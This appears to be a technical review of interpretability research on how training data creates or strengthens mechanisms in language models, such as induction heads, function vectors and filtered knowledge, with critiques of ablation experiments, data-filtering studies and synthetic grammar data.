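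This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that data can determine whether a structure forms at all, because it holds the architecture fixed and uses matched seeds. But the paper's conclusion that hierarchy is necessary goes too far, because the hidden state also makes the text more repetitive in a useful way. The same cue appears in every segment, and the query token after it depends mostly on a state that all the segments share. A token that followed the cue once is therefore more likely to follow it again, which is not the case in the flat data.

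Induction heads formed in models trained on Aoyama and colleagues' bigram text, which has no hierarchy of hidden states. A better flat control would match the hierarchical data on how often the cue recurs and how reliably it predicts the next token. The function-vector comparison needs a different control because, by design, copying activity from the earlier segments can't help with a flat query token. A low score could mean that the model has no function-vector mechanism, or only that there was nothing useful to transfer.

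The theoretical explanation of self-repair has a similar weakness. Let $\nu$ be the combined output of the other components, $\mu$ the output of the head to be removed, and $\phi$ the resulting score for the correct token. With curvature matrix $H$, the proof uses the approximation

$$\phi(\nu+\mu) \approx \phi(\nu) + \nabla\phi(\nu)^T\mu + \tfrac12\,\mu^T H\mu$$

The proof assumes that $\mu$ averages to about zero once the other components are known, so the middle term disappears, and that the last term is zero or negative on average. Under these assumptions, removing the head cannot lower the average score. But a head whose output averages to zero makes no consistent contribution, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The flat models also met the paper's tests for its geometric assumptions but did not show self-repair.

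For the larger experiment, the researchers generated documents from a grammar with sections, paragraphs, and sentences made of subjects, verbs and objects. Each document had its own ranking of common and rare words. The comparison text came from an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it. The researchers also measured OLMo-1B, an existing language model trained on natural text.

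When the training text was generated from the grammar, induction heads appeared abruptly at about step 6,000 and function vectors strengthened at the same time. Self-repair was stronger than in OLMo-1B. None of the three developed on the n-gram text. The middle layers also encoded much of the grammar's tree structure, and a simple probe recovered about 90% of the links between words.

"Large-scale" here refers more to the amount of data than to the size of the models. The synthetic-text models have 17 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as OLMo-1B, and were trained on 10 billion tokens. The researchers didn't train a large model on the grammar or measure function vectors in OLMo-1B. The similar learning curves suggest that grammar and natural text can lead to similar mechanisms, but they don't show that hierarchy causes those mechanisms in large models. The repetition problem also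 applies here, because document-specific word rankings make certain words recur within a document.

### Fine-tuning: new circuits or new uses for old ones?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. Early circuit studies suggested that it mostly adapts what is already there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew in advance. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a small transformation, called a wrapper, that made the ability appear changed or lost. Further training on a task that needed the old ability brought it back after a few steps.

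Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion about a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. Versions of the model fine-tuned on mathematics did this better, but largely with the same circuit as the original. When run alone in the fine-tuned versions, the components of that circuit outperformed the whole original model. The fine-tuned versions improved mainly because they handled information about the correct object's position better.

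Both results depend on the task the researchers chose. The Llama model could already track entities, so fine-tuning could improve a circuit that already worked. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) instead uses mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improves performance. The components in the circuits stayed mostly the same, but the connections between them changed considerably.

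Whether this counts as creation depends on what the original model could do. If existing heads pass information along new routes and can now compute something they couldn't before, they form a new circuit. If the original model already computed the answer weakly, fine-tuning has strengthened an existing circuit. Comparing only the models' components wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with its chat version. They used a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models. A feature that appears only in the chat model might be a product of fine-tuning, but the researchers found that the standard training method often labels shared features as new. With a corrected method, they still found features specific to the chat model.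 Fine-tuning can therefore add features, but fewer than the standard method indicates.

The wrapper result is also relevant to Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiment with parallel phrases, in which further training on altered text damaged in-context learning in GPT-2. The training might have destroyed the circuits, or the model might have stopped using their output. Training the model briefly on the original text would help distinguish these possibilities, since a return of accuracy within a few steps would suggest that the circuits were still there.

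### Comparing early and late data

In Jiang and colleagues' retrieval task, ten million examples did not teach the tiny models to retrieve values reliably when they started from random weights, but the same examples were enough for models whose attention layers had first learned to copy. Later data can therefore seem to create an ability that depends on structure from earlier data. Fine-tuning experiments need to compare different starting models as well as different fine-tuning data.

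Durability is harder to compare. Jain and colleagues found that old abilities remained intact beneath the changes made by fine-tuning, while Stern and colleagues found that training on natural text wiped out performance on artificial data. One likely reason is that fine-tuning is usually shorter than pretraining. Another is that pretraining does not reward preserving the exact rules of a bracket language, whereas the tasks used in fine-tuning often still depend on most of what the model learned earlier. Jiang and colleagues report that gains from procedural data persisted when they fine-tuned their models on language and code, but such gains can persist even if the original circuit has changed.

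None of these published experiments gives the same structured data to otherwise identical models either before, during or after ordinary training, and then tracks the same heads. Such an experiment would be simple at the scale of Hu and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models. Each model would see the same number of bracket tokens and the same natural text, and its initial weights would be tuned separately. The condition that mixes brackets into ordinary training would resemble experiments that scatter copying snippets through pretraining. The model that received brackets last would then need more natural text. Otherwise, its new structure would be measured right after it formed, while the other models' structure would be measured after long exposure to other data.

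## Testing whether a created structure is new and is used

Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz mixed copying exercises into ordinary training text to test whether the exercises improve in-context learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, they report that their smaller models developed more visible induction heads than models trained only on natural text, but relied on them less. Training data can therefore produce a structure that is visible but not load-bearing. A structure is visible if a score identifies it, as a high prefix-matching score identifies an induction head. It is load-bearing if removing it damages the behaviour researchers attribute to it.

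### Copying snippets in natural text

Their method, Bi-Induct, generates short snippets of random tokens. After a space, each snippet repeats its tokens either in the same order or backwards.

| Snippet | Example with five tokens |
|---|---|
| Forward copy | A B C D E – A B C D E |
| Reversed copy | A B C D E – E D C B A |

In the main experiments each half has 20 tokens, so a snippet has 41 including the space. A mixed version picks the direction at random each time. Before each natural document, the program inserts a snippet with probability

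$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of natural tokens so far and $T$ is the planned total. The rate starts at one snippet for every two documents and falls steadily to zero, which makes the average one for every four.

Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using three seeds for each condition. All models of a given size had the same number of training steps and the same sequence length, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text. This equal-compute comparison tests whether the snippets are more useful than the text they replace.

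The table compares natural text alone with the forward-copy version. "Few-shot" means the prompt contains a few solved examples. The function tasks are 19 short exercises, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list.

| | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, natural text | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, forward copy | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 14 benchmarks, natural text | 22.7% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
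| Few-shot accuracy on 14 benchmarks, forward copy | 21.9% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Few-shot accuracy on function tasks, natural text | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| Few-shot accuracy on function tasks, forward copy | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |

The snippets raised perplexity at every model size, though the difference in loss shrank from about 0.17 to 0.06. The increase seems to depend on the number of snippets rather than their length. In a preliminary test at 0.13B with half the usual rate, snippets of 11 tokens gave a perplexity of 23.8 and snippets of 1,001 tokens gave 24.0. Each snippet probably took up a whole training sequence, because Sabry and Belz chose not to pack short ones together, which would have saved compute.

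The benchmark scores hardly differ, but they are weak evidence. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, every model scored between 25% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the function tasks, which are more informative, the mixed version did slightly better than natural text at 0.5B (10.4%), but at 1B all three versions were about five points worse.

To find induction heads, the researchers scored every head in the finished models on sequences of 500 random tokens repeated once. With Bi-Induct, strong induction heads appeared about three layers closer to the input at 0.13B and about two layers closer at 0.5B. The experiment doesn't show whether they formed sooner in training. At 1B, the natural-text model's peaks were the highest and the closest to the input, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive score, compared with 6 in the forward-copy model. The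 paper's claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity is therefore too strong.

One reason may be that all the snippets have the same length. In a forward-copy snippet, the token to copy is always 20 positions before the current one. A head that always attends 20 tokens back can therefore complete every snippet without matching any tokens, but it would fail on the 500-token test sequences. Kawata and colleagues studied this kind of positional shortcut. Varying the snippet length would remove it.

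### What happens when the heads are gone

Sabry and Belz then set the output of the strongest induction heads to zero. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, but no layer has more than 24 heads, so 2% rounds up to one head per layer, or 12 heads in the smallest model and 30 in each of the others. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from every layer. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the function tasks.

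| Model | Heads removed | Natural text | Forward copy | Reversed copy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Top induction | −22.6 | −4.9 | −5.3 | −19.2 |
| 0.13B | Random | +17.0 | +7.3 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.5B | Top induction | −14.6 | −10.3 | −8.3 | −12.5 |
| 0.5B | Random | −4.2 | +3.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| 1B | Top induction | −19.5 | −14.5 | −12.9 | −8.7 |
| 1B | Random | −4.0 | −2.6 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

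At 1B, removing the top induction heads lowered the natural-text model's accuracy from 20.0% to 16.1% and the forward-copy model's from 15.2% to 13.0%. Removing random heads lowered accuracy only to 19.2% and 14.8%, respectively. Both models therefore use their induction heads, but the natural-text model loses more accuracy without them.

The 0.13B results are very noisy. Removing random heads appeared to improve the natural-text model by 17%, but its score rose only from 5.3% to 6.2%, and the reported spread for the intact model is also 0.9 points. The 22.6% loss is only 1.2 points. The spread itself is a rough guide, because it averages the spreads for individual tasks instead of measuring how much the average score varies between seeds.

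The results at 1B are more convincing. The natural-text model's loss of 3.9 points is three times its reported spread, although the difference between its loss and the forward-copy model's is less certain. Natural-text models also lost the largest percentage at all three sizes.

Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets recruited several redundant heads, so that others could take over when the strongest were removed. But the remaining accuracy might come from mechanisms unrelated to induction. Removing progressively more induction heads would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads are redundant, accuracy should eventually fall much further than when the same number of random heads are removed.

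The top induction heads also don't explain most of the natural-text model's advantage. The two 1B models differ by 4.8 points when intact and by 3.1 points with these heads removed from both. The extra natural text may have taught the model more about other things.

A model can also come to depend more on a structure without the structure becoming easier to detect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with a "looped" model that runs one block of eight layers twice. Both trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Their strongest heads had similar prefix-matching scores, but ablating larger shares of the induction heads damaged the looped model more than the ordinary one.

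The number of induction heads is a poor measure of copying ability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate component for copying. In one test, the main part of such a model had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the models with the separate component copied random sequences better.

### Two measures of in-context learning

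Researchers disagree about how much induction heads matter for in-context learning, partly because they measure that learning differently. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on early and late tokens in a text. Others measure few-shot accuracy, which depends on recognising a task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads. To score a head $h$ as a function-vector head, they shuffle the answers in the examples, replace the head's output with its average output on correct examples, and see how much the right answer $y$ gains:

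$$S_{FV}(h) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled examples},\ h \text{ replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

Ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. The two groups rarely overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so ablating induction heads can easily remove some of them too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. On the token-loss measure, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

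Kapl and colleagues found the same split in their 3-billion-parameter models. As the text went on, the extra loss kept growing without induction heads but soon levelled off without function-vector heads.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Without heads that help equally everywhere | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| Without heads that help mostly later | 3.25 | 3.00 | 0.25 |

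Removing the heads that help equally at every position does more damage, but it doesn't change the token-loss measure, which is only the difference in loss between the two positions. The measure can also improve because a model is worse at predicting early tokens. Kapl and colleagues' looped model gained more from context than the ordinary one but had a higher loss at the end of the text. A change in training data that harms early predictions could therefore look like better in-context learning.

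A model can also get few-shot questions right without relying on the correct pairing of questions and answers in the examples. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers in the examples, the accuracy of their 1B natural-text model fell only from 20.0% to 17.4%. Most of its score therefore came from other things, such as the format of the examples or what the model already knew.

These differences explain much of the disagreement. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports ablations of the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and of random heads from the same layers as a control. The control rules out a layer effect, but Yin and Steinhardt argue that such ablations can also remove function-vector heads. The Bi-Induct ablations didn't spare function-vector heads either, and ten of the 19 function tasks have the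 answer in the prompt, which favours plain copying, so they don't show how much induction heads contribute to other kinds of few-shot learning. Chen and colleagues measured the improvement from duplicated samples by token loss, so it doesn't settle that question either.

Ablating a finished model also shows only what the model uses at the end of training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help function-vector heads to develop, even if the finished model no longer needs them. Even if they do help, they aren't strictly necessary, because function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, where few heads had high prefix-matching scores.

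### The failed attempt at backward copying

The reversed-copy snippets are a harder test of whether data can create structure, because models trained on natural text show almost no sign, by Sabry and Belz's measure, of the heads that copying backward requires. Sabry and Belz call these "anti-induction heads", but *Copy Suppression* (2023) and Baker and colleagues use that term for heads that suppress repeated patterns, so "backward-copy heads" is clearer.

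In the sequence A B C D E – E D C B A, the token after the second D should be C. A previous-token head has stored "follows C" at the position of the first D. A backward-copy head can attend from the second D to the first D and copy that information into the prediction. An induction head relies on the same previous-token head, but uses the stored information to choose which position to attend to.

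Sabry and Belz measured each head's average attention from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. The highest score was about 0.04, in a 0.5B model trained on forward copies. At 0.13B, scores were around 0.01 or lower, even when training began with a reversed snippet before every document. By this measure, the direct training examples created no new structure. This result has several possible explanations, which different experiments would test.

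| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| Transformers can't learn to copy backwards | Train a model only on reversed copies |
| The score missed the mechanism | Measure the loss on new reversed snippets |
| The model learned a positional shortcut | Vary the length of the snippets |
| Natural text diluted the signal | Keep the proportion of reversed snippets high throughout training |
| The heads formed and then disappeared | Measure them throughout training |

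Research on fine-tuning makes the first reason unlikely. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used a formal model of what transformers can compute to show that copying should be no harder backwards than forwards. When they tested pretrained Llama and Qwen models on strings of 10 to 50 characters, however, the models did better forwards. Llama models showed the same asymmetry in a more practical task, listing software changes almost perfectly in their original order but making more mistakes in reverse.

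Fine-tuning largely removed the asymmetry. Veitsman and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model copied perfectly in both directions when the tokens were all different. However, the researchers report only runs in which the training loss reached zero. Training on backward copying strengthened the backward-copy heads. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy to zero, while ablating the induction heads had no effect.

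This shows that data can make a model depend on backward-copy heads, but it isn't clear evidence that the data created them. Ablating such heads in models without fine-tuning also damaged backward copying, so pretraining had apparently already produced weaker versions of them. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that natural text favours forward copying, which would explain why the backward heads were weak.

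Their training also differed from Bi-Induct in ways that could explain the contrasting results. The fine-tuning data contained only the copying task, and only the copied half counted towards the loss. A Bi-Induct model also has to predict the first half of each snippet, which is random. Veitsman and colleagues varied the length of the inputs and shifted their position numbers at random, which makes positional shortcuts much less useful. A reversed Bi-Induct snippet with 20 tokens in each half allows such a shortcut, because the positions of the current token and the token to copy always add up to 41. A head that used this rule would attend to the token before the match, and the backward-copy score would miss it.

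The score might also miss a backward-copy head that becomes active only after the model recognises a reversal, because Sabry and Belz computed it on sequences that repeat forwards, where copying backwards doesn't help prediction. They don't report how well any model predicts the second half of a reversed snippet, which would be the easiest test to run first. If the loss on that half is close to zero, the model can copy backwards in some way that the score missed. If the loss is high, the ability either never formed or disappeared during training, and testing earlier checkpoints could show which.

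### A procedure for testing new structure

Each step below rules out a different false conclusion. The earlier steps test whether the change in data caused the structure, and the later ones test whether the model uses and keeps it.

1. Train a matched baseline. Without one, a structure that ordinary text produces anyway can look like a result of the added data. Two baselines are better: one with the same total compute and one with the same amount of natural text. If added data displace natural text, the loss of that text can hide a benefit, and if they extend training, the extra compute can look like one.

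2. Evaluate all models on the same data. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a pattern in new test text for a new structure in the model, which is why the bracket experiment needs its two missing comparisons. The test should also have a different layout from the added data, as the 500-token sequences did, so that a positional shortcut doesn't pass for a general mechanism.

3. Use several seeds, to avoid mistaking luck for an effect of the data. If the change has no effect, a single changed model still scores higher than a single baseline half the time. With three models in each group, the chance that all the changed ones beat all the baselines is 1 in 20, and with five it is 1 in 252.

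4. Make an equally large change that lacks the target pattern. This rules out the possibility that any unusual text would have had the same effect. For Bi-Induct, the control could be snippets of 41 random tokens without repetition, added on the same schedule, but the study reports no such condition. The reversed snippets partly fill the gap, and the comparison isn't reassuring. At 0.13B, the natural-text model had two heads with induction scores above 0.5. With initial snippet rates of 25%, 50% and 100%, forward copying produced three, three and one, while reversed copying produced three, one and two.

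5. Vary the amount of added data. Testing only one amount could lead researchers to conclude that a structure can't form when the dose was simply too small or too large. The pattern of results also helps to distinguish creation from strengthening. A structure that already exists without the added data can only be strengthened, whereas a created one should be absent at first and appear above some threshold, as induction heads did in Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text. More is not always better, however. In the 0.13B models, mixed snippets produced four strong induction heads at the two lower rates but only one at the highest, where perplexity reached 32.8.

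6. Ablate the structure, which guards against treating a visible structure as a useful one. The control heads should come from the same layers, and the ablation should spare heads that are known to do another relevant job. Ablation still doesn't show that a head works in the way its label implies. In a replication included with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised pattern that covered only the first token and exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by ablating the head. Adding matches based on longer sequences recovered another 10%, so the simple description captured most of what the head did but not all of it.

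7. Test the model on unmodified text. This rules out a structure that works only on the patterns researchers added. It's best to repeat the ablation here too, because a model could improve on ordinary text for reasons unrelated to the new structure. Reporting the loss at each position as well as few-shot accuracy avoids the blind spots of either measure.

8. Remove the added data partway through training and continue on ordinary text. A structure that soon disappears may depend on constant practice, and measuring it just after it forms would make it look permanent. Bi-Induct goes some way towards this test, since only about 6% of the snippets fall in the last quarter of training. But the learning rate also declines over that period, so the natural text has less power to undo what the snippets built. Stopping them halfway, while the learning rate is still high, would be a more demanding test.

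Saving checkpoints throughout these runs also lets researchers trace where a structure came from. Kapl and colleagues did this for a 3-billion-parameter model that began with four layers and grew by copying layers during training. Of its 12 strongest induction heads, ten descended from two heads that already had high scores before any copying.

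## What this means for choosing training data and for interpretability

People who prepare training text routinely add and remove patterns, usually without checking how this affects the model's internal structure. They collapse whitespace, drop duplicates, discard pages that look like junk and write synthetic text to fill gaps. Researchers have tested few of these steps for such effects, and mostly in small models, so any prediction about a large model is partly an inference.

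### Cleaning web text

The most direct evidence is on collapsing whitespace. Wang and Murfet collapsed it in their small model's training text, which broke up the spacing fin and seemed to harm predictions only on runs of spaces. A larger model trained on such text would probably get worse at indentation, which in Python determines which lines belong to a loop, but nobody has shown this. The effect would also depend on whether the tokenizer has single tokens for long runs of spaces. A cautious developer could collapse spaces in prose but not in code.

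Removing repetition from training data can strengthen or weaken induction heads, depending on the kind of repetition. Deduplication removes passages that recur across documents. Hernandez and colleagues found that such passages can weaken copying, so removing them should strengthen induction heads. However, their experiment added duplicates to a clean dataset instead of removing them from a real one. Other filters remove documents that contain a lot of internal repetition. Induction heads learn from that kind of repetition, so these filters could weaken them.

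In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They measured loss but not circuits, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Filter | What it discards | Text left | Structure it might affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as unlikely to be English | 28.2% | Features for other languages |
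| Repetition | Pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | Induction heads |
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of common words like "the" | 50.4% | Responses to code, tables and data records |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that fail any of these tests or similar ones | 13% | All of the above |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-rated pages, after the RefinedWeb filters | 2.1% | All of the above, though fewer duplicates might help copying |

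The repetition filter probably delays induction heads but doesn't prevent them. The heads still formed when Chen and colleagues deleted the most influential samples, many of which were highly repetitive. Ordinary articles also repeat names and terms. Discarding markup should have a similar effect, since LaTeX and XML were prominent among the deleted samples. Even the unfiltered text in this experiment had lost its web markup, because software extracts the text from each page's HTML before any filter runs.

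Filtering also becomes less useful as models grow. In models with at least 330 million parameters, Mohri and colleagues found that the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered versions. Their 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that keeping only the best 3% of text worked best with little compute, but progressively lighter filtering worked better as compute increased.

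This doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would outperform training on the RefinedWeb version only at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest pretraining runs. Their small samples contained few duplicate documents, so the results provide little evidence about deduplication.

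### Where the junk might go

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad data with components that don't interact with those it uses for good data. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. The tasks have non-overlapping inputs, and the model's rank $r$ limits how many directions it can learn. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the directions in the data, the lowest possible error is

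$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

Suppose three useful tasks each contribute one direction, with strengths 3, 2 and 1. A model of rank 3 can learn them all. If the data also include a junk task of strength 1.5, the rank-3 model has to drop the weakest useful task, which raises its loss on the useful tasks by $1^2 = 1$. A model of rank 4 can learn all four tasks.

If transformers behave similarly, noisy text would add structure to a large model without changing the rest, but displace useful structure in a small one. In one experiment that fits this idea, researchers added documents with shuffled words to the training data. With enough training, most of these additions improved a 330-million-parameter model's predictions on average. The improvement vanished for the first token of a document, where there are no earlier words to show whether the text is shuffled. This is expected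 if the model first identifies the kind of document it is processing. But the experiment didn't look for separate components. A direct test would be to ablate the heads that matter most on shuffled documents and see whether predictions on ordinary text get worse.

### Synthetic examples for weak grammar

Developers can also use synthetic text to correct a particular weakness. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tried this with BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

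They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times, and chose the nine tests on which it scored below 50%. For each test they then trained a new model with 1% of the web text replaced by synthetic documents. A language model wrote these documents in many genres and included the tested construction in each one, so the million new tokens contained only about 3,000 examples of it. A control model received the same amount of random synthetic text. The table gives the percentage accuracy on six of the nine tests.

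| Construction | Web text only | Random synthetic text | Targeted synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "It's herself who…" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| "There" with words like "every" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| "Who" or "that" across several clauses | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| "Herself" with a distracting noun | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

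Eight of the nine scores improved, although two of those eight stayed below 50%. The largest gain was on sentences like "Only the nurses who the doctor had trained have ever complained." Moving "only" to "the doctor" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because "only" no longer applies to the clause that contains "ever". About 30 examples, or 0.01% of the training text, were enough to raise the "It's herself who" score to 72.3%.

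The average scores across all 67 tests generally stayed about the same or improved slightly, but scores on individual tests changed in unexpected ways. Synthetic text meant to improve the score for "there" also raised the score for "only" from 20.9% to 45.4%, about half the gain from text aimed at "only" itself. The study reports one score per condition and doesn't measure how much scores vary between seeds. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which trained five reference models for its own grammar experiments, found standard deviations of 8.7 points for the "It's herself who" construction and 7.9 for the distracting noun. The gains of more than 40 points are well outside that range. Those of 12 or 13 points are less certain, and the three-point drop on the last test is probably noise.

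The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show that the new text created a grammatical circuit. A model could prefer "It's herself who Anna blamed" to the ungrammatical "It's herself who blamed Anna" by learning that a noun usually follows "It's herself who", without connecting "herself" to Anna. That rule doesn't help on the test that didn't improve. There, "The girl who phoned the boys has hurt herself" differs from its ungrammatical partner only in the last word, "themselves", and the nearest noun, "boys", matches the wrong answer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the distance between "girl" and "herself" and the distracting noun make this construction hard, and suggest that it may need many more examples.

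*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that amplifying the output of certain attention heads in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters improved its performance on BLiMP. Researchers could try the same in the GPT-2 model trained only on web text. If amplifying a head fixed that model's failure on the "only" test, the model already had the relevant structure but used it too weakly. If no head had that effect, and ablating one in the retrained model erased the gain, the case that the synthetic text had created new structure would be much stronger.

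### Why deleting documents can leave a pattern behind

Wang and Murfet warn that one pattern usually appears across many examples, so a simple filter may miss much of it or disturb other patterns. For example, a repeated pair of tokens can occur in text on any subject, so no keyword identifies it.

Even a pattern with an obvious keyword can be awkward to remove from training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies how a model picks up a preference for an animal from text that never mentions it, so the training text must not name the animal. Filtering out the letters "cat" would also remove "category" and "scatter". Filtering by token can also remove unrelated words, because "bearish" is split into the token for "bear" and a suffix. After training, the researchers used a larger model to check for references that their filter had missed.

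Grammar is harder still, because a model can learn a rare construction from related, more common ones. Deleting every example of the rare construction would leave this indirect evidence in place. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses filters that mark the direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena, to study it separately from the indirect evidence.

Useful evidence can also appear in short passages of unrelated documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Removing every page that contained such phrases would mean discarding a lot of English. They therefore compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

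Their token filter relied on interpretability. They picked out about 600 medical features in a sparse autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, used the features to label a sample of text, and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier marked medical tokens throughout the training text. In one version of the experiment, the marked tokens stayed in the context but did not count towards the loss, as in HAPAX. In a stricter version, they also replaced the marked tokens in the context with a blank marker.

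With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects hardly changed.

Rathi and Radford also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test what information remained in the models. The probe could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but it was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. Filtering seems to have removed finer distinctions within medicine but kept the distinction between medicine and other subjects. A probe shows only that information is present, though, not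 which circuit uses it.

Removed knowledge may also come back quickly. In a *DETER* (2026) experiment, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to reach an unfiltered model's loss. Adding a training signal that worsened medical predictions raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Fast relearning doesn't prove that the old structure survived, because knowing general language and biology gives a model a head start in medicine. But a model that scores low on medicine right after filtering may still have some of what it needs to relearn it.

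As with induction heads, removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. But token filtering can't remove evidence that nobody recognises. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves medical ability without containing any medical knowledge.

### Evidence from larger models

Several experiments have changed the pretraining data of models with at least 1 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence comes more from test scores and less from circuits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), the largest deletion experiment among these, used a series of rules and classifiers to remove documents related to biological threats.

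| Study | Largest model | Change of data | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şahin and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Repeated pairs excluded from the loss | Head scores and ablations at 1 billion; task scores at both sizes |
| Sabry and Belz | 1 billion | Copying snippets added | Head scores, ablations and task scores |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens or documents removed | Loss, exams and linear probes |
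| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Documents on one subject removed | Knowledge benchmarks |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | Shuffled brackets before text | Benchmarks |

Measurement is becoming less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues applied their attribution method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the computation it needed grew more slowly than model size. Wang and Murfet report that they can leave out many attention heads when measuring susceptibilities and still get similar results. It is still difficult to retrain a large model several times to find out whether the calculated change of data works.

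Wang and Murfet's idea is to re-weight the data only briefly, then let training on ordinary text finish building the structure. That could work for induction heads, which help predict ordinary text anyway. It is less promising for a structure like the bracket fin, because ordinary text contains few long runs of brackets to maintain it.

Results about general quality filters don't carry over to targeted deletion. Mohri and colleagues found that low-quality data harms larger models less, but Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens affected larger models more. *DETER* suggests that filtering may become more important at scale, because a large model might have enough capacity to keep medical knowledge while learning from a signal meant to suppress it.

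### What data changes add to interpretability

Changing the data lets researchers test an explanation of why a structure formed, which ablation can't do. For example, Wang and Murfet's whitespace experiment confirmed their guess about where the spacing fin came from. In HAPAX, several abilities still developed under training that prevented most induction heads from forming, which counts against the popular theory that those abilities depend on induction heads.

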